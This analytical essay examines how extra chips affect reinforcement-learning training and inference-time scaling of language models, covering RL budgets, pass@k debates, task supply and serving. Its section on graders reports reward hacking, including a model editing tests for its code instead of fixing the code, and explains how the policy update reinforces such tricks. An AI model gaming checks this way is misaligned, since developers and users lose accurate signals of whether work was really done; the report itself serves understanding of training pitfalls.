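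He checked this against OpenAI's chart for o3, o1's successor, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised accuracy from about 26 to 88 per cent. At the rates on the two charts, a 60-point gain would take a 4,300-fold or 7,400-fold increase, so his figure is rounded up. The comparison still holds, because RL needs nearly twice as many tenfold increases as inference-time compute for the same gain.

Tenfold increases in RL have so far been cheap because RL started from almost nothing. If RL initially adds 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a factor of 5.5. Ord thought one or two more tenfold increases might be affordable, and that later progress would have to come mostly from letting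 models compute longer on each task.

Ord also estimates that a gain like those between successive GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This estimate is much less certain. He assumes that a thousandfold increase in inference-time compute gives the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, and one of his two sources for that studied board games. He then doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, to convert inference-time compute to RL compute. An error in either step would change the result by a large factor.

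The argument's main weakness is that it projects OpenAI's past results forward as if the method will stay the same. Companies have a strong incentive to find methods that let models learn more from each rollout, and Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of method can change both the ceiling and the speed of learning. The data are also narrow, because as far as Ord knows, OpenAI has published RL training curves only for AIME. He finds that GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 for the same scores. That would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the amount.

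RL can be worth its cost even at the exchange rate Ord gives. If ten times as much RL saves two-thirds of the tokens a model needs for each task, a company with many users recovers the cost. Suppose it spends 1 unit on RL and 20 on serving customers. Increasing RL tenfold would cost 9 more units and cut the cost of serving customers at the same quality by about 13. A company with few users would not recover the cost this way.

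### Reinforcement learning's share of the training budget

DeepSeek's post-training initially used little compute compared with pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining V3 and 5,000 for all post-training, about 0.2 per cent as much. DeepSeek then used V3's base model for R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by RL without first imitating worked examples. Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the pretraining. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes for V3, the RL would cost $200,000 and the pretraining $5.3 million. R1 itself went through further training stages, which these figures exclude.

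In June 2025, Patel and AJ described RL spending as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart that, by Ord's reading, showed about as much computing power used for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not quite reached this level by November. The xAI chart comes from a launch video, which is weaker evidence than a published count of chip-hours.

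Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on RL in 2026 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, pretraining would have cost roughly $12 million for Pro and $7 million for Flash. Pro uses 42 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.3 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Flash uses 15 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 48 trillion tokens.

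| Model | RL compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Chip-hours, all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | About 13% | Reported RL cost, estimated pretraining cost |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 21% | Reported RL cost, estimated pretraining cost |

The last two figures leave out an intermediate training stage before RL, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two because Xiaomi may have used different chips or paid different prices. Even so, RL's share at Xiaomi appears to have been several times larger than in R1-Zero and far smaller than in Grok 4. If the estimate for Pro is right, ten times as much RL would cost $26 million and raise the combined cost of pretraining and RL from about $15 million to $38 million. That is expensive but feasible for a large company,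 but another tenfold increase would raise the total to about $270 million.

On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. Both scores rose steadily as spending increased. *MiMo-V2.6* also reports gains in office workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity. These results are Xiaomi's own, as are two of the tests. Xiaomi had also trained the models on examples of agents at work before RL, which accounts for some of their final ability.

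Xiaomi's costs for Pro also help estimate how many trainer chips an inflow would require. Generating rollouts took 43.8 per cent of the RL cost, policy updates 43.5 per cent, and grading, which Xiaomi does partly with models that compare several solutions, 12.7 per cent. Inference therefore cost only about 1.3 times as much as training. Khatri and colleagues used four generating chips for every training chip in their standard runs, and Alibaba used five. If all of Xiaomi's costs were for similar chips, and 100,000 H20s do the work of 18,000 to 33,000 H800s on agentic tasks, those H20s would need 14,000 to 25,000 H800s as trainers. That is about four times the estimate from Alibaba's ratio, so the trainer pool is a more likely bottleneck.

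Figures for one successful run leave out the experiments that led to it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented American models, reports that developers had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because RL theory is less developed than pretraining theory. Post-training took about nine days, though pretraining used most of the GPU-hours.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

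Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

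Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves Problem A in 40 per cent of attempts and Problem B in 2 per cent. RL raises the success rate on Problem A to 90 per cent but lowers it on Problem B to 0.1 per cent.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Pass@100 | 93% | 55% |

A user who wants one good answer is much better off with the RL-trained model. But someone who can check 100 answers would do better with the base model, which has an 87 per cent chance of solving Problem B at least once in 100 attempts, compared with about 10 per cent after RL.

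Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that RL improved scores when models had few attempts, but that base models matched or overtook the trained ones when both had many. They concluded that RL mainly strengthens ways of reasoning that the base model already tends to use. On this view, more rollouts only bring pass@1 closer to what the base model could achieve in many attempts.

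A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues published evidence against this view. They used a method called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and reported that it learned solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities. One possible explanation for the different results was that other researchers had stopped training too early. But training length can't be the whole explanation, because in later experiments, runs of the same length sometimes produced such strategies and sometimes didn't.

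Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. RL most often raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), especially in maths, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on maths problems raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, training on maths alone and training on maths and code had opposite effects on pass@1024.

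These comparisons are less reliable when the final answer is easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 on AIME therefore doesn't prove that the base model can reach the answers by reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding by Wen and colleagues that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model scores higher.

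Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. This doesn't show that RL invented the strategy, because a base model that uses a strategy in 2 per cent of attempts has a 72 per cent chance of not using it in any of 16 attempts. In the paper's mathematical model of RL, shifting preferences among existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k.

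Chess makes this easier to study, because software can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, showed them examples of chess reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

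The evidence best fits the view that RL can make rare successes common but has great difficulty when there are none to learn from. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 160 has a 96 per cent chance. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, even 160 rollouts will probably all fail. More inference chips could therefore extend RL to somewhat harder problems, but each halving of the chance of success roughly doubles the number of rollouts needed. The practical benefit is uncertain. When Khatri and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 32 while keeping the total fixed, the curves hardly changed.

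For users, the distinction may matter less than the debate suggests. A programming agent that succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts can do work that nobody would give to one that succeeds in 2 per cent, even if both use the same strategies. But the distinction does affect how much a developer can improve an agent without a better base model.

### Weak and strong starting models

A better starting model gains more from RL. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and ran RL from many points in their pretraining. Models that were better at predicting moves in unseen games after pretraining solved more puzzles after a given amount of RL. Each tenfold increase in RL also added more solved puzzles for models pretrained on more data.

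They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text before RL on maths problems. Both experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, but larger models from other developers also fit the pattern. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL.

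For a laboratory with a weak base model, more RL is therefore a poor use of scarce chips. In the chess experiments, a small budget was best spent almost entirely on pretraining, and RL's best share grew with the budget, from 5 to 32 per cent for the model with 20 million parameters. A formula fitted to all the chess runs gave a best share of about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These percentages may not carry over to large language models, but they suggest that RL and pretraining work best together.

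Chinese and American developers have published the weights of many strong models, so a company with a weak model can download one of these and use its chips for RL instead of pretraining. It then starts at a higher level and should improve faster than it would with its own model. The limit on RL therefore depends on the best model a company can obtain, so Leicht's requirement that someone must pretrain the base model is a weaker obstacle for a single company than for a country trying to lead.

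Such a laboratory still has to consider what training its downloaded model has already had. If the model has already been through a lot of RL, the easiest gains may be gone, which could explain why Intellect-2 improved so little on QwQ-32B. A base model, or one with little training on the tasks the laboratory cares about, has more room for improvement. Xiaomi used MiMo-V2.6 to train a smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, which it published, and reports that RL improved the smaller model further on several kinds of task.

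The model may also lose abilities that the laboratory doesn't train. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, RL on maths always improved maths, but its effect on other subjects varied with the model and the test. When Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, their scores on other subjects often moved in opposite directions. A company that wants a narrow improvement, such as better programming, can accept some losses elsewhere, but improving a general model requires RL on a wide range of tasks, which uses more chips and makes the result harder to predict.

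A laboratory with a strong base model and little RL so far has the most to gain from an inflow of H20s, but its advantage over competitors may not last. Flash, the smaller MiMo model, scored 65.7 on DeepSWE after RL, compared with 58.4 for Pro before RL. After its own RL, Pro reached 72.6. Similarly, a Chinese company could use RL to overtake a rival's larger model that has had less RL, but would probably fall behind again once the rival did as much.

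## What else must grow with the chips

A company that receives 100,000 H20s can have them generating text soon after installation. To turn that text into useful rollouts, the company also needs suitable tasks, graders that score attempts correctly, and software that can run a very large number of attempts at once. Without these, the extra chips produce rollouts that leave the model unchanged or teach it something harmful.

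### Tasks the model sometimes solves

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the task | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Groups of 64 with both outcomes |
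|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 50% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Extra chips allow larger groups of attempts at each problem, which help when successes or failures are rare but not when the model always succeeds or always fails.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build RL environments. Several wanted the model to solve a new task in at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A task the model never solves may be impossible because of a mistake, so someone has to solve it independently before the developer can trust it. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Nearly every group of 16 attempts would still include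 both successes and failures at that point, so the reason is presumably that a harder task would teach the model more.

Training therefore uses tasks up. A task that the model solves in 2 per cent of attempts today may be useless once the model improves, so a company that trains faster needs new tasks sooner.

### Graders that a model can fool

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Patel and AJ say Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. In some software tasks, a model can also find the answer in later versions of the program that the task's designer forgot to remove.

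The policy update treats a rollout that fools the grader the same as a real success. If one rollout in a group of 16 fools the grader and the other 15 fail without cheating, the first gets an advantage of about +3.87 and the others get about −0.26 each. The update then makes the trick more likely in later rollouts.

With more chips, this problem appears sooner. Suppose a model finds a loophole once in 100,000 rollouts. At 10,000 rollouts a day, it will find the loophole about once every ten days, and at a million a day, about ten times a day. At the higher rate, engineers have less time to notice before the model learns to use the loophole regularly.

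Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying their rewards and monitoring the model's behaviour. Chips can help with the testing, but people still have to decide what counts as a proper solution.

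### The price and number of tasks

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. An environment that copies a simple website costs about $20,000, while a good replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. One such replica may support hundreds of tasks.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for RL tasks. They expected an attempt at a typical task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4's output, 64 attempts would cost $480. Using the task in five training runs or experiments would bring the total to $2,400. Spending too little on the task would therefore waste much more on computing than it saved.

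The three work for Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. Their estimate is probably too high, because a developer pays less for its own computing than customers pay for access to a model. They also price every token as output, though some of the text comes from the environment and is cheaper to process. Their argument shows that a cheap task that teaches nothing is a poor bargain, but not that a developer should spend as much on tasks as on computing.

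The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how many tasks an inflow of chips would use. If each H20 generates 100 tokens a second in these very long rollouts, a task's 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens take 89 chip-hours, or $164 at the rental price of $1.85 an hour. That speed is about a seventh of the best that Ant Group's engineers measured for R1 with much shorter texts. At that rate, 100,000 H20s would process 27,000 tasks a day. If the company used each task five times, it would need about 2 million new tasks a year. These would cost $400 million to $4 billion, compared with $1.6 billion to rent the chips for the year.

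A company with too few trainers to use more than 37,000 H20s for rollouts, as in one of the earlier estimates, would need fewer tasks, about 730,000 a year. It could lower that number by generating more rollouts per task or reusing tasks more often, though each repetition would probably teach the model less.

Software can produce some kinds of task cheaply. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, draws on 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. The software that builds the collection keeps changes that solved a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and the software then runs the tests with and without the change. At least one test must fail without the change, and every test that failed must pass with it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per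 cent of the original changes.

Another method, SWE-smith, inserts bugs into working programs, so it can produce several tasks from one program. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. At the rate estimated above, 100,000 H20s would get through that many tasks in less than a day.

People disagree about whether automatically generated tasks are good enough. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes a common explanation for why large increases in RL on software tasks haven't sped up progress more. The explanation is that companies increased computing power but couldn't find enough good environments quickly, so results should improve a lot once they do. The essay is sceptical of this, as its title suggests. If the explanation is right, the recipient of a sudden inflow of chips would repeat the mistake, because it would have even less time to find good tasks.

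A company that suddenly has more chips than it can use loses little by running them on mediocre tasks. It should still be willing to pay more for good tasks, since they are now scarcer than chips. But money alone may not produce good tasks quickly. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that experts aren't very hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. They also heard from a founder whose company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality.

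### The supply of tasks in China

Chinese developers can buy tasks that American companies have already written. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) identifies at least nine American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories and says Mercor, one of the largest, sold software environments to Alibaba. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources cited in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this total includes other kinds of data and that nobody has published a separate figure for RL environments.

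Even if all $500 million went to tasks, it would buy between 250,000 and 2.5 million at the usual prices. A large inflow of chips to one company could therefore require more tasks than all six companies now buy, especially if that company wanted expensive ones.

Sellers have good reason to meet the extra demand, because selling an existing environment to another customer costs almost nothing and the environment loses value as models improve. An exclusive environment costs four or five times as much as one the seller can also offer to others. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories have bought the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI, which saves them from testing many poor ones. A Chinese company could therefore expand its stock much faster by buying environments than by writing every task itself. It would still have to check that tasks designed for a stronger model aren't too hard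 for its own.

ChinaTalk argues that buying proven environments also saves scarce chips, and cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70 per cent of RL time. The saving must be much smaller than 70 per cent, because the buyer still needs rollouts in good environments and avoids only those it would have wasted in bad ones.

Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge, another American company, contributed a great deal to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. They also reported in January 2026 that Chinese investors were trying to establish domestic suppliers. Osawa reports in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* (2026) that by September one such supplier was valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders. Investors evidently expected demand to grow, but those orders equal only 6 per cent of what the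 six laboratories reportedly spend in America each year.

The United States hasn't restricted this trade the way it has restricted chips. If it did, Chinese companies would have to rely more on their own suppliers and on automatically generated tasks, and they would take longer to put new chips to good use.

### Environments that start slowly or fail

Chips can sit idle even when the task is good. Gao and colleagues timed each part of an RL iteration while training an 8-billion-parameter model on software repairs with 32 H800s. Five iterations without failures averaged 366 seconds each. Text generation took only 54 per cent of that time, while policy updates took 23 per cent and starting the environments took 15 per cent.

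Making generation twice as fast would have cut the iteration from 366 to about 268 seconds, a speed-up of 1.37 times. Even if generation had taken no time, the iteration would have lasted 169 seconds. Running different parts of the iteration at the same time can hide some of that remaining time.

In five other iterations, some environments failed to start properly. The average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78 per cent of the rollout time. Each software task runs in a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs. When hundreds of servers download and start containers at once, they can overload the network, disks and processors.

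Such failures affected about one iteration in ten in Alibaba's production clusters, a rate that would have raised the average in the small test by only about 4 per cent. Larger batches make the problem worse if every rollout must wait for the slowest. If each environment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to start, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent in a batch of 128 and 92 per cent in a batch of 25,000, the size Xiaomi used.

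Good engineering can largely solve this. Alibaba stored copies of the containers near the servers that needed them, which raised the success rate above 99.99 per cent. Gao and colleagues also let each rollout proceed independently, so one slow environment didn't delay the others. In tests with random delays added to the environments, independent rollouts made iterations 1.23 to 2.27 times as fast, with the largest gain where the delays varied most.

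Another way to speed up generation is to start more rollouts than needed and stop the rest once enough have finished. Starting 432 rollouts instead of 256 made generation up to 1.62 times as fast. A company with spare chips can easily run the extra rollouts. However, if the slowest rollouts are usually those that require the most reasoning, discarding them could leave the model with less practice at long tasks.

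These methods didn't remove all the waiting in Alibaba's large production run. Its longest iteration took an hour and a half, and the training GPUs were idle for up to 62 per cent of an iteration, waiting for enough rollouts. Over the whole run, removing this wait would have cut training time by at most 22 per cent. More chips for generating rollouts would have helped when there were too few, but not when a few long rollouts held up the batch. In every iteration, the longest answer was more than five times the average length, and in one it was nine times.

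### Updates that have to follow one another

Adding chips lets a company generate more rollouts at once, but it doesn't shorten the longest one. The company also can't calculate the 500th update before the 499th, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

Suppose a training run requires 500 updates, the longest rollout in each batch takes an hour, and each update takes 10 minutes. If every rollout must come from the current model, each cycle takes 70 minutes and the run takes about 24 days. Doubling the number of chips that generate rollouts would let the company produce twice as many per cycle, but the run would take just as long.

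If the company allows some staleness, it can start new batches before older ones finish. With a staleness of one, the hour of writing and 10 minutes of training span two updates, so an update can happen every 35 minutes. In general, if a rollout takes L minutes, an update takes U minutes and the permitted staleness is S, the shortest time between updates is (L + U) / (S + 1) or U, whichever is longer.

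| Permitted staleness | Time between updates | Time for 500 updates | Most batches in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 minutes | 24 days | 1 |
| 1 | 35 minutes | 12 days | 2 |
| 3 | 17.5 minutes | 6 days | 4 |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 3.5 days | 6 |

Extra chips shorten the run here because the company needs them to generate several batches at once. Once the run is down to 3.5 days, the time spent on updates becomes the limit, and only a faster trainer pool can shorten the run further.

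The table assumes that 500 stale updates improve the model as much as 500 fresh ones. Gao and colleagues got their best results with a staleness of one, which would make the 12-day run the best choice. If the more favourable results of Khatri and colleagues also hold for hour-long agentic tasks, a 3.5-day run is possible.

Larger batches are another way to use extra chips. They make the direction of each update more reliable, because chance successes and failures partly cancel out. A company might then change the weights more each time and finish in fewer than 500 updates. But the random error falls only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

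The experiments by Khatri and colleagues give little support for this. Batches 2.7 times as large raised the final pass rate, but the run needed 4.4 times as many GPU-hours to reach the midpoint of its improvement. If GPU-hours per update grew in proportion to batch size, the run needed about 1.6 times as many updates to reach that point. Larger batches therefore seem better at raising the final pass rate than at reaching it sooner.

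The H20's fast memory helps a little with the longest rollouts. If half of a one-hour rollout is decode, the H20 saves about five minutes because it decodes a single text 19 per cent faster than the H800. The other half hour may be spent running programs or waiting for websites. Patel and AJ note that some computer tasks already take several hours and each iteration slows down as tasks get longer. Extra chips will therefore do less to shorten a run as developers train on longer tasks.

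### Servers, power and staff

Most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no GPUs, so a company that expands agentic RL needs many more of these servers too. Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot's system can run more than 10,000 environments at once. If 100,000 H20s each worked on 12 rollouts at a time, they would need 1.2 million environments. Maths problems need far less server capacity, since many require only a program that checks the answer.

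The company also needs electricity. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 40 megawatts, and their servers and cooling add considerably to that. The company doesn't need all this power at one site, because the chips that generate the model's outputs can be in different places.

Finally, RL needs much larger engineering teams than pretraining, according to Patel and AJ. It is unclear whether Chinese companies have enough suitable engineers. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found that Chinese laboratories asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. The low Chinese figures may reflect a preference for recruiting graduates more than a shortage of experienced staff. But a company that has never run RL on this scale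 would need time to learn how, even if it could hire enough people as soon as the chips arrived.

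## What more computation adds to a finished model

A company that lacks the tasks or trainers for more RL can still run its finished model on new H20s as soon as the chips work. Extra inference chips let the model spend more computation on one task, which can give a better result, or work on more tasks at once. They also let researchers run more experiments and generate more synthetic data for the next model.

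Without further development, a model can do more on a given task only if it uses more computation on that task. Serving a million users instead of 100,000 may be worth a great deal of money, but it doesn't enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Experiments and synthetic data help only when the company trains another model, which again takes trainer chips.

### Ways to spend more on one task

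A longer chain of reasoning lets the model try another approach or detect a mistake. Extra chips do little to speed up a single chain, because the model generates it one token at a time.

In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task many times, and a checker picks an attempt that passes. For a program, the checker can be a set of tests. Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only for questions with short answers, such as a number, because two good programs or essays are rarely identical.

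In search, a second model checks the work before it is complete. The first model writes several possible first steps, the second scores them, and the software continues only from the most promising. If the scores are reliable, this avoids the computation that repeated sampling uses on attempts that went wrong early.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues studied search and a method in which the model adapts its answers to the question. The best method depended on how hard the question was. Choosing the method to suit each question took less than a quarter of the computation of best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model picks the best of many complete attempts. On questions that a small model sometimes got right, extra computation let it beat a model 14 times as large.

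The choice between longer reasoning and voting also depends on how many chips are idle. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on maths problems, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning gave more accuracy per token, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast because the chips could generate the attempts in parallel. A company short of chips should therefore prefer longer reasoning, while one with chips to spare can use voting to save time.

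### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a task in 2 per cent of attempts, the pass@k formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. It therefore seems that a company could get good results from a poor model by running it 100 times.

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the model and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts at a tenth of the tasks and can't solve the others. Its average success rate is still 2 per cent, but it can't solve more than 10 per cent of the tasks, however many attempts it makes.

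Or suppose that the tasks are equally hard, but the checker accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers. Of 100 attempts, about two will be right, and the checker will also accept about five that are wrong. An accepted answer picked at random has only a 29 per cent chance of being right.

| Attempts | Equal tasks, perfect checker | Nine tasks in ten impossible, perfect checker | Equal tasks, weak checker |
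|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 29% |

With the weak checker, more attempts can't raise the result above 29 per cent, because right and wrong answers accumulate in the same proportion. Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60 per cent, a majority vote over 100 attempts is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

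Real tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had an early DeepSeek coding model repair faults in real programs. It solved 15.9 per cent of them in one attempt and 56 per cent in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent in one attempt. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of repairing each fault, it would have solved 97 per cent of them within 20 attempts. But 44 per cent were still unsolved after 250, so its chance on many of these must have been close to zero. A programmer also benefits from the extra attempts only with tests good enough to pick out a correct repair.

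### Larger budgets for the same model

Newer models make much better use of large token budgets. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from its work with the security company Irregular on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models used to stop improving early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from errors. Since November 2025, new models have made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

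The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the tokens, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. In AISI's illustration, a model solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60.

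In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 per cent on software engineering tests. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute's explanation is that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Earlier results from METR, another evaluation group, had suggested that the gains may not be universal even in software.

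AISI also estimated time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. At the smaller budget, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out, so using twenty times the tokens raised the horizon as much as about 13 months of new models.

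A larger token budget doesn't fully substitute for a newer model, however. AISI also tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into completely. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Eighteen months of development therefore improved results far more than a tenfold increase in computation did. AISI found that newer models also gain more from each increase, and that Anthropic's later Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

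More reasoning doesn't always cost more. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at several settings that control how long the model reasons. The table shows four of these settings and the cost of each full run, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's software keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

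| Reasoning setting | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, raising the reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 points and cut the cost by nearly half. A model that thinks longer about each move probably makes fewer moves, and so rereads the game's history less often. Changing the software helped more than any amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports something similar for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where keeping the reasoning and condensing the history also reduced the number of tokens the model wrote. Laboratories short of chips can make such improvements without importing anything.

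Extra reasoning adds little once a score is near its ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at its high setting and 90.4 per cent at its maximum, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). When a score is far below the ceiling, the model itself may be the obstacle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the highest score among the Chinese models tested between June and November 2026 in ARC Prize's *Results*. The gap between the best Chinese and American models may be narrower than this suggests, because Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models and the larger Kimi K3 has no score on that test.

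### Sixty-eight open problems in mathematics

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered especially important and difficult, and Epoch AI turned them into a test in September 2026. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

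They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and other changes to its software. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

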